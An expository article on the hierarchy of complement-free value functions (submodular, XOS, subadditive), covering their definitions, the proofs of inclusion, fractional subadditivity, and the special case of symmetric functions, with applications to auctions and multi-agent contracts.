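# Symmetric Submodular, XOS and Subadditive Value Functions: Definitions, Hierarchy and Use in Procurement and Contracts

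## What are the submodular, XOS and subadditive classes, and how are they nested?

A value function f assigns a number f(S) to every subset S of a given set of agents or items. Economists and computer scientists use such functions to describe what a bidder would pay for a package of radio licences, what a firm earns from a group of engineers, or how likely a project is to succeed when a particular group works on it. Nearly all of the literature assumes that f is normalised, meaning the empty set is worth nothing, and monotone, meaning a set is worth at least as much as any of its subsets.

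A pool of n agents contains 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a billion for 30 agents, so it is impractical to list the value of f for every set or to find the best team by trying them all. This difficulty arises even when each agent can only work or not work. In that case, the problem of the principal (the party who hires the agents and receives the value they create) comes down to choosing which agents to contract with (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*).

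Theorists make the problem manageable by assuming some structure in f, most often a limit on complementarity. Agents or items are complements when they are worth more together than apart, like the left and right shoe in Feige, Feldman and colleagues (2014), *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes*. They are substitutes when they are worth less together than apart, like the shirts in Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, where a shopper would pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one, and still only $10 for both. The 2002 paper arranged the complement-free functions into a hierarchy whose three main classes, from narrowest to widest, are submodular, XOS and subadditive functions.

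### Value queries and demand queries

A full table of f takes exponential space, so algorithms access f through queries. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) lists the two standard kinds. A value query takes a set S and returns f(S). A demand query takes a price for every agent and returns a set S that maximises f(S) minus the total price of its members. In a market for goods, this is the bundle a buyer would choose at those prices. For hiring, *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) interprets it as the set of actions the principal would choose if she carried them out herself.

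Demand queries are the stronger tool, since they can also be used to compute f(S). The method is due to Blumrosen and Nisan, and *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) sets it out in detail. For an agent j in S, the agents outside S are priced so high that no optimal answer includes them, the other members of S are priced at zero, and j is priced at t. The answer includes j if j adds more than t to the rest of S, and leaves j out if j adds less, so a search over t finds exactly how much j adds. Removing j from S and repeating the process until no agents remain gives contributions that sum to f(S). The number of queries grows only with the size of S and the number of digits in the values.

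The reverse fails, because reproducing one demand query can take exponentially many value queries, according to *Optimization with Demand Oracles* (2011). A function from Feige (2007), *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive*, shows why. In an example with a million agents, a random group T of 1,000 is hidden among them, and the value of a non-empty set S is the larger of 100 + |S|/1000 and the number of members of T in S. The hidden group is worth 1,000, while a random team of 1,000 contains about one member of T and is worth 101. A value query reveals something about T only if the set contains at least 100 more members of T than expected by chance, which practically never happens when the set is chosen without knowing T. A single demand query at a price of ½ per agent returns T.

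A short description of f does not always make demand queries easy to answer. Feige takes a graph in which every vertex is an agent with d edges, and defines the value of a team as the number of edges that touch it. This function is submodular, and the graph describes it compactly. But a team of k agents is worth the full dk only if no edge joins any two of them. Finding such a team is NP-hard, so demand queries on this function are NP-hard too.

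### The definitions, with agents who differ

The marginal contribution of agent i to a set S is f(i | S) = f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), the value i adds to S. In an **additive** function, this contribution is the same for every set S that excludes i, so f(S) is a sum of fixed individual values. For example, the value of three couriers who each deliver their own parcels is additive.

Suppose three interpreters speak overlapping sets of languages. Ines speaks French, Tom speaks French and Dutch, and Ruth speaks French and German. An agency can sell French for 2, Dutch for 1 and German for 2, in thousands of euros a week, and needs each language only once.

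| Team | Languages | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | French | 2 |
| Tom | French, Dutch | 3 |
| Ruth | French, German | 4 |
| Ines and Tom | French, Dutch | 3 |
| Ines and Ruth | French, German | 4 |
| Tom and Ruth | French, Dutch, German | 5 |
| All three | French, Dutch, German | 5 |

Ines adds 2 to an empty office and nothing to an office that already has a French speaker. A function is **submodular** if an agent's marginal contribution never rises as the team grows. That is, f(i | T) ≤ f(i | S) whenever S lies inside T and i is outside T. Every coverage function is submodular, because an agent adds only what the team does not already cover, and the uncovered part never grows as the team does. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of spectrum licences for overlapping regions, where the value of a set of licences is the population its regions cover together.

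An additive value with a cap is also submodular. For example, suppose a depot can accept 4 tonnes a day and three drivers can bring 2, 2 and 4 tonnes. Each driver adds the smaller of their load and the remaining room, which shrinks as drivers join. Equivalently, f is submodular if and only if f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for every two sets A and B, a form that is often easier to use in proofs.

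A function is **XOS** if it is the maximum of several additive functions. For example, the value of a team that picks the best of several work plans is XOS if each plan assigns every member a fixed value and adds these up. Suppose a museum can build a catalogue around pictures or essays. In the picture plan, the photographer is worth 4 and the writer and translator nothing. In the essay plan, the writer and translator are worth 3 each and the photographer nothing. The photographer is worth 4 alone or with either colleague, but all three together are worth 6 because the team switches to the essay plan. The function is not submodular, because the translator adds nothing to the photographer alone but adds 2 to the photographer and writer.

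A function is **subadditive**, or complement-free, if f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T) for all sets S and T. In the interpreter example, suppose a new client will sign a contract worth x if all three interpreters are on call. The full team is now worth 5 + x, and every smaller team keeps its value. Splitting the three into one person and a pair gives 2 + 5, 3 + 4 or 4 + 3, all equal to 7, and overlapping pairs give at least 7. So the function stays subadditive as long as x is at most 2.

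A function is **supermodular** if an agent's marginal contribution never falls as the set grows, the reverse of the submodular condition. For example, a surgeon alone can see outpatients, which is worth 1 to a clinic, and an anaesthetist alone is worth 0, but together they can operate, which is worth 10. The anaesthetist adds 0 to an empty clinic and 9 to one that already has the surgeon.

The submodular class contains two smaller classes, OXS and gross substitutes. In an OXS function, several jobs each take one agent, different agents suit different jobs, and a team's value is that of its best assignment to the jobs. Formally, each job contributes a "unit-demand" function, which values a team at the worth of its best member. OXS functions belong to the gross substitutes class, in which raising the price of one agent never lowers the demand for another. The capped depot is not in this class,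 as Lehmann and colleagues show. When the small drivers' prices are 0 and 1 and the large driver's is 2, the best choice is the two small drivers. If the first small driver raises his price to 2, the best choice is the large driver alone, so the second small driver is dropped although his price has not changed. Gross substitutes functions are exactly those for which a greedy procedure answers every demand query correctly by adding the agent with the largest surplus until nobody has a positive one.

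### Why each class lies inside the next

An additive function is submodular because its marginal contributions never change. An XOS function is defined by a list of additive functions, so showing that a submodular function is XOS requires constructing such a list. Lehmann and colleagues construct one additive function for each ordering of the agents, crediting each agent with what he or she adds to those earlier in the ordering.

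It remains to check that the largest of these functions is f itself. Take a set A.

1. Choose an ordering in which the members of A arrive first. Their credits add up step by step to f(A), so at least one additive function on the list gives A its exact value.
2. Now take any other ordering. A member i of A may arrive after some agents who are not in A, so i's credit is a marginal contribution to a larger set than the members of A who came earlier. Submodularity makes that credit no greater than what i adds to those earlier members alone. Summed over A, the credits come to at most f(A).

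The maximum over all orderings is therefore f(A). For the interpreters (without the new client), the six orderings produce only three different lists of credits, which differ only in who gets the credit for French. If Ines arrives first, Ines, Tom and Ruth get credits of 2, 1 and 2. If Tom arrives first, they get 0, 3 and 2, and if Ruth arrives first, they get 0, 1 and 4.

The step from XOS to subadditive is shorter. For an XOS function f and a set U, one of the additive functions in the maximum equals f on U, and none of them exceeds f on any set. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues call this the additive supporting function of f on U; call it a. Let U be the union of S and T. Then

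f(S ∪ T) = a(S ∪ T) ≤ a(S) + a(T) ≤ f(S) + f(T).

The first inequality holds because a is additive and non-negative, so elements in both S and T count twice on the right. The second holds because a never exceeds f. Lehmann and colleagues instead prove that the maximum of two subadditive functions is subadditive. Since additive functions are subadditive, every XOS function is too.

Both inclusions are strict. The museum catalogue example is XOS but not submodular, and the interpreters example with x = 2 is subadditive but not XOS, as shown later. Lehmann and colleagues proved strictness with functions that depend only on team size.

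### Fractional covers, and why they give XOS

Submodularity and subadditivity are properties that one can test on the values of f, while the definition of XOS describes a way to construct f. In *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?*, Dobzinski, Feige and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction and describe gross substitutes as fitting neither pattern, because the definition arose as the condition under which a certain auction ends in an equilibrium. Feige did, however, find a property equivalent to the XOS definition that one can test on the values of f.

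Subadditivity bounds the value of S by covers made of whole sets. If A and B between them contain S, then f(S) ≤ f(A) + f(B). Feige's property also allows sets to count in part. Give each of several sets T₁, T₂, … a weight αₖ between 0 and 1. These weighted sets form a fractional cover of S if, for every member of S, the weights of the sets that contain that member add up to at least 1. A function is fractionally subadditive if

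f(S) ≤ Σ αₖ f(Tₖ)

for every set S and every fractional cover of it.

In the interpreter example, a weight of ½ on each of the three pairs is a valid cover, because each person belongs to two pairs and so has total weight 1. This cover bounds the value of the full team by (3 + 4 + 5)/2 = 6, whereas no cover that uses smaller teams whole gives a bound below 7. The full team is worth 5 + x, so fractional subadditivity requires x ≤ 1. Submodularity requires x = 0, since otherwise Ines would add x to Tom and Ruth but nothing to Tom alone. Feige makes the same comparison for three items where every set of one or two is worth 1. The three together can be worth at most 2 if the function is subadditive, 3/2 if it is fractionally subadditive, and 1 if it is submodular.

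Fractionally subadditive functions and XOS functions are the same class. The supporting additive function is enough to show that every XOS function is fractionally subadditive. Let a be the supporting function of f on S, with value aᵢ for agent i, and take any fractional cover of S by sets Tₖ with weights αₖ. Each f(Tₖ) is at least a(Tₖ), so Σ αₖ f(Tₖ) ≥ Σ αₖ a(Tₖ). Each member i of S appears in the right-hand sum with total weight at least 1, so that sum is at least Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ = f(S).

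To prove the other direction, that every fractionally subadditive function is XOS, Feige uses linear-programming duality, which says that a minimisation problem with linear constraints has a partner maximisation problem with the same optimal value. For a fixed set S, the minimisation problem is to find the fractional cover of S with the smallest total Σ x_T · f(T), where x_T is the weight on set T. Covering S by itself with weight 1 gives f(S), and fractional subadditivity means that no cover gives less, so the minimum is f(S). The partner problem assigns a non-negative share yᵢ to each member i of S and maximises the sum of the shares, subject to the condition that the shares of the members of any set T add up to at most f(T). By duality, this maximum is also f(S). With a share of zero for everyone outside S, the optimal shares form an additive function that equals f on S and is at most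 f on every other set. The maximum of these functions over all S is f, so f is XOS.

Feige remarks that the equivalence is a straightforward variation of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem from cooperative game theory, which concerns a group of players who receive a service together and must divide its cost. A division is in the "core" if no subgroup would pay less by buying the service separately for its own members. By the theorem, such a division exists exactly when the cost function is fractionally subadditive with respect to the group. For value functions, the shares divide credit so that no subgroup gets more than it could have produced by itself. With x = 1 the interpreters' full team is worth 6, and credits of 1 for Ines, 2 for Tom and 3 for Ruth work, since each pair then receives its own value of 3, 4 or 5. With x = 2 there are 7 units to divide. Each person is in two pairs, so the pairs'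 credits must add up to 14, but they can be at most 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. No such division exists, so the function is not XOS.

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, extended this equivalence from sets of items to the outcomes of several auctions that run simultaneously. Bangachev and Weinberg (2023), in *q-Partitioning Valuations*, used it to define intermediate classes between XOS and subadditive. *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) presents the idea as splitting a set into at most q groups and requiring supporting prices only for the groups, not for their individual members. With q = 2 the requirement is the same as subadditivity, because two groups can share f(S) without either exceeding its own value exactly when their values add up to at least f(S). With q equal to the number of items, the groups may be single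 items, and the requirement is XOS. Each increase in q between these two cases gives a strictly smaller class.

One way to measure the gap between two classes is to approximate a function in the wider class from below by one in the narrower class, and find the smallest factor by which the approximation must fall short on some set. Every subadditive function on m items has an XOS function within a factor of the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for 100 items. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026) uses this result to extend an auction guarantee from XOS to subadditive bidders. The gap between submodular and XOS functions is far larger, of the order of √m. Dobzinski and colleagues connect these gaps with practice, noting that value queries work well for many problems with submodular functions and poorly for XOS functions, whereas the best algorithms for XOS and subadditive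 functions often achieve similar results. They add that a small factor need not have consequences in every setting.

### Hidden complements

Under a subadditive value function, two sets of workers cannot be complements when their values are measured from the empty set, but they can be complements once the buyer has already hired someone. Suppose the agency has hired Ines, and x = 1. Tom alone would then add 1 and Ruth alone would add 2, but together they would add 4. Tom and Ruth are therefore complements given Ines, although the original function is subadditive and even XOS.

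Lehmann and colleagues call these hidden complementarities, and state a result that they credit to Topkis: f is submodular exactly when, for every set R of agents already held, the remaining function f(· | R) is subadditive. The proof in one direction is short. If f is submodular, its marginal contributions fall as sets grow, and this remains true when R is present from the start, so f(· | R) is submodular and therefore subadditive. In the other direction, apply subadditivity of f(· | R) to two single agents i and j:

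f(i | R) + f(j | R) ≥ f({i, j} | R) = f(j | R) + f(i | R ∪ {j}).

Canceling f(j | R) on both sides gives f(i | R) ≥ f(i | R ∪ {j}), so adding one more agent to the team never raises i's marginal contribution. Any superset of a team can be built by adding agents one at a time, so f is submodular.

Lehmann and colleagues took this as a reason to treat submodularity, rather than subadditivity, as the right notion of a complete lack of complements. It also matters when hiring or selling in stages. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, builds a mechanism for two bidders that first gives away a random portion of the items and then auctions the rest. The auction stage is safe against manipulation for subadditive bidders, but after the giveaway, bidders value the remaining items by how much they add to those already received. These added values are always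 submodular if the original values are, but they may not be subadditive when the original values are, so Qiu's result holds only for submodular bidders.

### The auction results behind the hierarchy

The hierarchy began as a way to classify bidders in combinatorial auctions, where a seller has many different items, bidders state values for bundles, and the task is to divide the items so that the total value is as large as possible. The name XOS comes from the bidding language and stands for an exclusive choice (XOR) among combinations (OR) of bids on single items (S). Earlier computational work had mostly studied bidders who want a whole package or nothing, an extreme form of complementarity. Lehmann and colleagues thought this odd because most of economic theory assumes diminishing returns.

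Their main algorithm takes the items one at a time, in any order, and gives each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value to what that bidder already holds. If every bidder's value function is submodular, the resulting division is worth at least half as much as the best possible one.

The proof removes one item at a time. If the first item goes to bidder j, who values it at p, the remaining items form a smaller auction in which j's values are marginal values on top of that item. The best division of the full auction, without the first item, is also a possible division in the smaller one. The bidder who had the first item in that division loses at most p, because by submodularity the item added no more to that bidder's bundle than it was worth alone, and no bidder valued it alone above p. Bidder j also loses at most p, because j's other items are worth at least their old value minus p.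 Removing the item therefore lowers the best possible total by at most 2p and the greedy total by exactly p. Repeating the argument for each remaining item shows that the greedy total is at least half of the optimum. The argument can be repeated only because j's marginal values are still submodular, and so have no hidden complements.

The factor of one half is tight for this algorithm. Suppose the first bidder values item 1, item 2 or both at 1, and the second bidder values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 0. If the tie over item 1 goes to the first bidder, item 2 adds nothing for either bidder and the total is 1. Giving item 1 to the second bidder and item 2 to the first yields 2. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with two bidders, one additive and the other additive with a cap, because an algorithm that finds it could also solve the knapsack problem of picking numbers that add up to a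 given total.

The problem is much harder when bidders may have arbitrary complements. It is then NP-hard even to come within a factor close to the square root of the number of items, so with 10,000 items no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than a hundredth of the optimum unless P = NP. Lehmann and colleagues also studied intermediate cases. If an item's marginal value may grow as the bidder gets more items, but never to more than *a* times what it was with fewer, the greedy method still guarantees a fraction 1/(1 + *a*) of the optimum. Feige and colleagues later defined a hierarchy of classes whose lowest level is XOS and whose highest contains every monotone function. At level *k*, an algorithm with demand queries guarantees a fraction 1/(*k* + 1) of the optimum.

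Lehmann and colleagues left open whether any efficient algorithm can guarantee more than half the optimal welfare for submodular bidders, and whether any guarantee of this kind extends to all subadditive bidders. Feige proved a guarantee of one half for subadditive bidders and showed that doing better is NP-hard. For XOS bidders he matched an earlier guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, which is also the best possible. For submodular bidders, value queries alone are enough to guarantee 1 − 1/e, and Feige and Vondrák (2010), in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*, improved on this by a small constant using demand queries.

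All of these guarantees assume that bidders report their values honestly. The greedy method gives bidders a reason to lie, and Lehmann and colleagues prove that no payment rule can remove this incentive. Their example has two items, sold one after the other, and one rival whose bids are fixed. A bidder who values the items at 11 and 10 and the pair at 18 wins both and pays some amount p. If she instead values them at 9 and 10 and the pair at 19, she wins only the item worth 10 to her and pays q. For both types of bidder to report honestly, p − q would have to be at most 8 for the first type and at least 9 for the second.

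According to Qiu, the best known deterministic truthful auctions for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders guarantee only about a 1/√(m/log m) fraction of the optimum with m items, whereas algorithms that ignore incentives guarantee a constant fraction. For gross substitutes bidders, an auction can find the exact optimum and make honesty an equilibrium. But Qiu proved in October 2026 that if honesty must be each bidder's best strategy however the others behave, no deterministic auction with a reasonable amount of communication guarantees a constant fraction, even for gross substitutes bidders. This result assumes that the auction never pays bidders and that honest bidders never lose money.

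## What becomes of the classes when only the size of the team counts?

The classes are easiest to understand when a team's value depends only on its size. Such a value function is called **symmetric**. It is specified by n values instead of 2ⁿ, namely f(1), …, f(n), where f(k) is the value of any team of k agents and f(0) = 0. The marginal contribution of the k-th agent is m(k) = f(k) − f(k−1), so f(k) = m(1) + … + m(k).

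Suppose each reviewer of a report independently has an even chance of spotting an error in it. Then k reviewers find the error with probability f(k) = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The k-th reviewer adds m(k) = 2⁻ᵏ to this probability, which is ½ for the first, ¼ for the second and ⅛ for the third.

### When symmetry is a fair assumption

In auctions, symmetric functions fit the sale of many identical items. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Pricing Multi-Unit Markets*, give as examples general-admission concert tickets, shares in a company's stock-market launch, and pizzas at a restaurant that closes for the night when the dough runs out. The nearest equivalent for hired agents is crowd work. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*, point out that crowdsourcing platforms can make it hard to tell workers apart, and that output depends largely on the volume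 of work. A museum that wants volunteers to transcribe 10,000 index cards cares how many people turn up but hardly cares who they are.

The agents' costs may differ even when the value depends only on the number of agents, a setting that Aharoni and colleagues call partially symmetric. The cheapest team of size k then consists of the k agents with the lowest costs, so the principal still only has to choose k.

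A function is symmetric exactly when swapping a team member for an outsider never changes the team's value. Symmetry therefore fails whenever skills differ in a way that matters to the buyer, as they do in most offices. In the agency example, Ines alone is worth 2 and Ruth alone is worth 4. In the clinic, a surgeon and an anaesthetist can operate but two surgeons cannot.

### Four conditions on a sequence

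For symmetric functions, each class can be described by a condition on the numbers f(1), …, f(n). Ezra and colleagues list these conditions for the four complement-free classes, and supermodular functions have a condition of the same kind.

| Class | Condition, for all sizes up to n |
|---|---|
| Additive | f(k) = k·f(1) |
| Submodular | m(k+1) ≤ m(k): marginal contributions never rise |
| XOS | f(k+1)/(k+1) ≤ f(k)/k: the average per agent never rises |
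| Subadditive | f(a+b) ≤ f(a) + f(b) |
| Supermodular | m(k+1) ≥ m(k): marginal contributions never fall |

A symmetric function is **additive** exactly when f(k) = k·f(1) for every team size k. In an additive function each agent has a fixed value, and by symmetry that value is f(1) for everyone. Conversely, if f(k) = k·f(1), then f is the additive function that gives every agent the value f(1).

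**Submodular.** Any agent who joins any set of k others adds m(k+1). A function is submodular if no agent adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, which here means m(k+1) ≤ m(k) for every k from 1 to n−1. Equivalently, value is a concave function of team size. The supermodular condition is the same with the inequality reversed.

**XOS.** Suppose first that f is XOS, and take a set S of k agents, with k at least 2. Let a be the supporting additive function of f on S, so that the credits aᵢ of the members add up to f(k) and a exceeds f on no set. The member with the smallest credit has at most the average, f(k)/k. Drop that member. The remaining k−1 agents have credits of at least f(k) − f(k)/k, and since a never exceeds f,

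f(k−1) ≥ f(k)·(k−1)/k.

Dividing by k−1 gives f(k−1)/(k−1) ≥ f(k)/k, so the average never rises.

For the converse, suppose that the average f(k)/k never rises as k grows. For each non-empty set T of size k, define an additive function that assigns f(k)/k to each member of T and 0 to every other agent. Its value on T is exactly f(k). If another set S shares j agents with T, the function's value on S is j·f(k)/k. This is at most f(j), because j is at most k and the average never rises, and f(j) is at most f(S) because f is monotone. So none of these functions exceeds f on any set, and for each set at least one of them equals f. Therefore f is their maximum, which makes it XOS.

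Ezra and colleagues instead derive the condition from fractional covers. They cover a set of j agents by all its subsets of size i, with equal weights. Each agent belongs to a fraction i/j of these subsets, so the weights must add up to j/i to cover every agent once. Fractional subadditivity then gives f(j) ≤ (j/i)·f(i), which is the same condition on averages. It is also equivalent to k·m(k) ≤ f(k).

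**Subadditive.** Two disjoint sets of sizes a and b have a union of size a+b, so the condition in the table is necessary. It is also sufficient. If S and T overlap, replacing T with the part of it outside S leaves the union unchanged, and by monotonicity that part is worth no more than T.

These conditions give a much shorter proof that the classes are nested. The number f(k)/k is the average of the first k marginal contributions, and if the contributions never rise, their running average cannot rise either. So a submodular sequence is XOS. If the average never rises, then f(a+b)/(a+b) is at most f(a)/a and at most f(b)/b, and so

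f(a+b) = a·f(a+b)/(a+b) + b·f(a+b)/(a+b) ≤ f(a) + f(b).

So an XOS sequence is subadditive.

### Sequences that separate the classes

With two agents, submodular, XOS and subadditive all mean f(2) ≤ 2f(1). With three agents, the classes differ. If f(1) and f(2) satisfy that inequality, f(3) can be at most 2f(2) − f(1) for a submodular function, 3f(2)/2 for an XOS function, and f(1) + f(2) for a subadditive function. Lehmann and colleagues separate the classes with two sequences that fall between these limits.

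The sequence (2, 2, 3) is XOS but not submodular. It could describe a warehouse team with one forklift. Either one person drives it and earns 2 an hour while the others stand clear, or everybody unloads by hand and earns 1 each. A team of one or two is therefore worth 2, and a team of three is worth 3. The marginal contributions are 2, 0 and 1, and the rise from 0 to 1 violates submodularity. The averages are 2, 1 and 1, which never rise, so the function is XOS. Lehmann and colleagues write it as the maximum of four additive functions. Three of them each assign 2 to a different agent and nothing to the others, and the fourth assigns 1 to every agent.

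The sequence (2, 3, 5) is subadditive, since 2 + 2 ≥ 3 and 2 + 3 ≥ 5. It is not XOS, because its average value per agent rises from 1½ for two agents to 1⅔ for three. Lehmann and colleagues argue directly that if an additive function gives three agents a total of 5, some two of them get at least 3⅓, but any two agents are worth only 3. The sequence also has hidden complements, because a buyer who already has one agent gains 1 from adding one more and 3 from adding two.

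An XOS sequence can have rising marginal contributions over almost its whole length. Aharoni and colleagues use a sequence that, apart from a tiny correction, is

f(k) = k² + k + n² + n for k from 1 to n.

The first agent contributes n² + n + 2, and after that m(k) = 2k, so each new agent adds more than the one before. Yet f is XOS. The average f(k)/k never rises as long as k·m(k) ≤ f(k), which here reads 2k² ≤ k² + k + n² + n, or k² − k ≤ n² + n, and this holds for every k up to n. With ten agents the values run from 112 for one agent to 220 for all ten:

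| Team size k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(k) | 112 | 116 | 122 | 140 | 182 | 220 |
| m(k) | 112 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| f(k)/k | 112 | 58 | 40.7 | 28 | 22.8 | 22 |

From the second agent on, each agent adds more than the one before, as one would expect of people who work better together. The function is still XOS because the first agent adds so much that each later one adds less than the average value per agent of the team it joins. If the same formula continued past ten agents, the average would stay at 22 with the eleventh and rise with the twelfth, and the function would no longer be XOS.

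### Chords from the origin

From the XOS condition, Aharoni and colleagues derive the inequality

a·f(k) ≤ f(ak),

where a is a fraction between 0 and 1 and ak is a whole number. Three quarters of a team, for instance, are worth at least three quarters of what the whole team is worth. The proof takes one line, because the average value per agent is at least as high in the smaller team. Taking a = (k−1)/k gives back the condition on averages, so the two statements are equivalent.

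They call this the "concavity property", a name that can mislead because the property is weaker than concavity. It requires the graph of f to lie on or above the straight line from the origin to any point of the graph, up to that point. Concavity requires the same of the line between any two points of the graph. The sequence (2, 2, 3) has the property but is not concave. The line from the origin to its last point has heights 1, 2 and 3, and the graph never falls below it, but the line from the first point to the last has height 2½ at size two, where f is only 2. The ten-agent example is more extreme, because it has the property even though the line between any two non-adjacent points from size one onwards lies above the graph in between.

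Subadditive functions have a weaker version of the property. Splitting a team of k agents into r equal groups shows that f(k) ≤ r·f(k/r), so half the team is worth at least half the team's value, and a third is worth at least a third. This guarantee fails for fractions such as two thirds. With values (2, 3, 5) for one, two and three agents, two agents are worth 3, which is less than two thirds of 5.

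A similar hierarchy, with all the inequalities reversed, was known for functions of one continuous variable long before the auction literature. Bruckner and Ostrow (1962), in *Some Function Classes Related to the Class of Convex Functions*, studied continuous, non-negative functions on the positive half-line with f(0) = 0. They call f star-shaped if f(ax) ≤ a·f(x) for every a between 0 and 1, or equivalently if f(x)/x never decreases. A function is superadditive if f(x+y) ≥ f(x) + f(y). They proved that every convex function is star-shaped, that every star-shaped function is superadditive, and that neither converse holds. Reversing the inequalities turns convex into concave, star-shaped into the chord property of Aharoni and colleagues, and superadditive into subadditive. Bruckner and Ostrow's proof that star-shaped functions are superadditive is the argument about averages given above, with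 the inequalities reversed.

Bruckner and Ostrow also place a class between convex and star-shaped, the functions that are convex on the average. A function f is convex on the average if F(x), the mean value of f between 0 and x, is convex. The function f(x) = x² − x³ belongs to fewer of these classes as the interval grows. Starting from 0, it is convex up to 1/3, convex on the average up to 4/9, star-shaped up to 1/2, where f(x)/x = x − x² stops rising, and superadditive up to 2/3.

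A non-negative superadditive function never decreases, because f(x+y) is at least f(x) + f(y), but a subadditive function can, so theorists have to assume separately that value functions are monotone.

The 1962 paper also asks how a function known only on an initial interval can be extended within its class. The mirrored question matters to a buyer who has tried small teams and wants to know how much a larger one could be worth. Suppose five agents are worth 70 and the next five add 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, so that ten are worth 100. If f is submodular, each further agent adds at most 4, so fifteen agents are worth at most 120. If f is XOS, the average value per agent cannot rise above 10, so the limit is 150. If f is only subadditive, the limit is f(10) + f(5) = 170. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) derives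 bounds of this kind for set functions when the buyer knows the values of only some teams. The bounds never loosen, and often tighten, from subadditive functions to XOS to symmetric submodular ones.

### How far apart the classes can be

Every symmetric subadditive function is within a factor of 2 of a symmetric submodular one, whereas without symmetry the gap between submodular and XOS functions alone is of order √m for m items. Ezra and colleagues prove the factor of 2 by finding the smallest function in the narrower class that lies on or above a given function f.

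For XOS the smallest function above f has the value

f*(i) = the largest of (i/j)·f(j) over all j ≥ i

at size i. In other words, it raises each point of the graph to the highest line that runs from the origin to a point at the same size or further right. For (2, 3, 5) the result is (2, 3⅓, 5). To see that f* is never more than twice f when f is subadditive, split a team of j agents into groups of at most i. This takes fewer than j/i + 1 groups, so f(j) ≤ (j/i + 1)·f(i), and therefore (i/j)·f(j) ≤ (1 + i/j)·f(i) ≤ 2f(i).

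The smallest submodular function above f stretches a string over the top of the graph, starting at the origin. It turns (2, 2, 3) into (2, 2½, 3) and (2, 3, 5) into (2, 3½, 5). At size i the string lies on a line from some point k ≤ i to some point j ≥ i, and its height there is

((j−i)·f(k) + (i−k)·f(j))/(j−k).

Since f(k) ≤ f(i) and the earlier bound on f(j) still holds, the height is at most f(i) times (1 + j(i−k)/(i(j−k))). The fraction is at most 1 because j ≥ i, so the factor is again at most 2.

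Neither factor can be much smaller than 2. For the step from subadditive to XOS, suppose a team of all 100 agents is worth 2 and any smaller nonempty team is worth 1. This function is subadditive, but any XOS function nowhere below it must give 99 agents at least 1.98. For the step from XOS to submodular, suppose a larger forklift lets one driver earn 10 while hand work still earns 1 per person. Then f(k) is the larger of 10 and k. With 1,000 agents, any submodular function nowhere below f must give ten agents at least 18.9, where f gives them 10.

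Ezra and colleagues apply the factor to a seller who posts a single price for all items before the buyers arrive. If the buyers' values are XOS and the seller knows only the distributions they are independently drawn from, a well-chosen price secures at least half of the best expected total value. For subadditive buyers, the approximation loses another factor of 2, which lowers the guarantee to a quarter.

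### Gross substitutes, OXS and submodular become one class

For symmetric functions, the submodular class is the same as its two subclasses, gross substitutes and OXS. Lehmann and colleagues take this fact from earlier work. To prove it, let m(1), …, m(n) be marginal contributions that never rise. Suppose there are n jobs, each agent can do at most one, and job j is worth m(j) whoever does it. A team of k agents does best by filling the k most valuable jobs, which are worth m(1) + … + m(k) = f(k) in total. This is the form of an OXS function, so every symmetric submodular function is OXS and therefore also satisfies gross substitutes.

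The capped depot violates gross substitutes because its drivers carry different loads. If all three carried 2 tonnes under the same 4-tonne limit, teams of one, two and three would be worth 2, 4 and 4, and the value function would satisfy gross substitutes. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that some submodular functions on m items cannot be approximated by any gross substitutes function within a factor better than the order of log m / log log m. Every concave function of an additive function, such as a capped sum, can be approximated by a gross substitutes function within a logarithmic factor. Symmetric submodular functions are the special case in which the additive function counts 1 for everyone, and they are themselves gross substitutes.

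When a firm divides its staff between two sites in the best way, the combined value function is submodular if each site's function is symmetric and submodular. Pooling the two sites' lists of jobs shows this. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with three different agents in which the combined function is not submodular. One site values the agents at 3, 5 and 3, with a team's total capped at 6, and the other values them at 1, 2 and 0 with no cap. Together the sites get 5 from the second agent alone, 6 from the first and second, 6 from the second and third, and 8 from all three. The third agent adds 1 to the second alone, but 2 to the first and second together.

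The coincidence of submodularity and gross substitutes depends on exact symmetry. Lehmann and colleagues show that the function 1 − 2⁻ᵏ from the reviewers example stays submodular when the value of each set changes by any amount up to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. They also show that for three or more items the gross substitutes functions have measure zero, so a function with randomly disturbed values almost surely falls outside the class. With nearly identical workers, the value function therefore stays submodular under small disturbances, but in general it satisfies gross substitutes only approximately.

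### Every value function has a symmetric profile

Even when agents differ, we can define f̄(k), the average value of a team of k, as the mean of f over all sets of size k. Relabelling the agents in every possible order and averaging the n! resulting functions gives the same number. Feige and colleagues use this step to replace an arbitrary function with a symmetric one in a proof about approximation.

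Averaging a function over all relabellings of the agents keeps it in its class. Each relabelled function stays in the class because the definitions do not depend on the agents' names, and an average of functions in a class also belongs to the class. Submodularity, subadditivity, supermodularity and XOS (written as fractional subadditivity) are each a list of linear inequalities between values of f, and averaging preserves such inequalities. Gross substitutes and OXS have no such list, but every function in either class is submodular. Its average is therefore symmetric and submodular, and every symmetric submodular function belongs to both classes.

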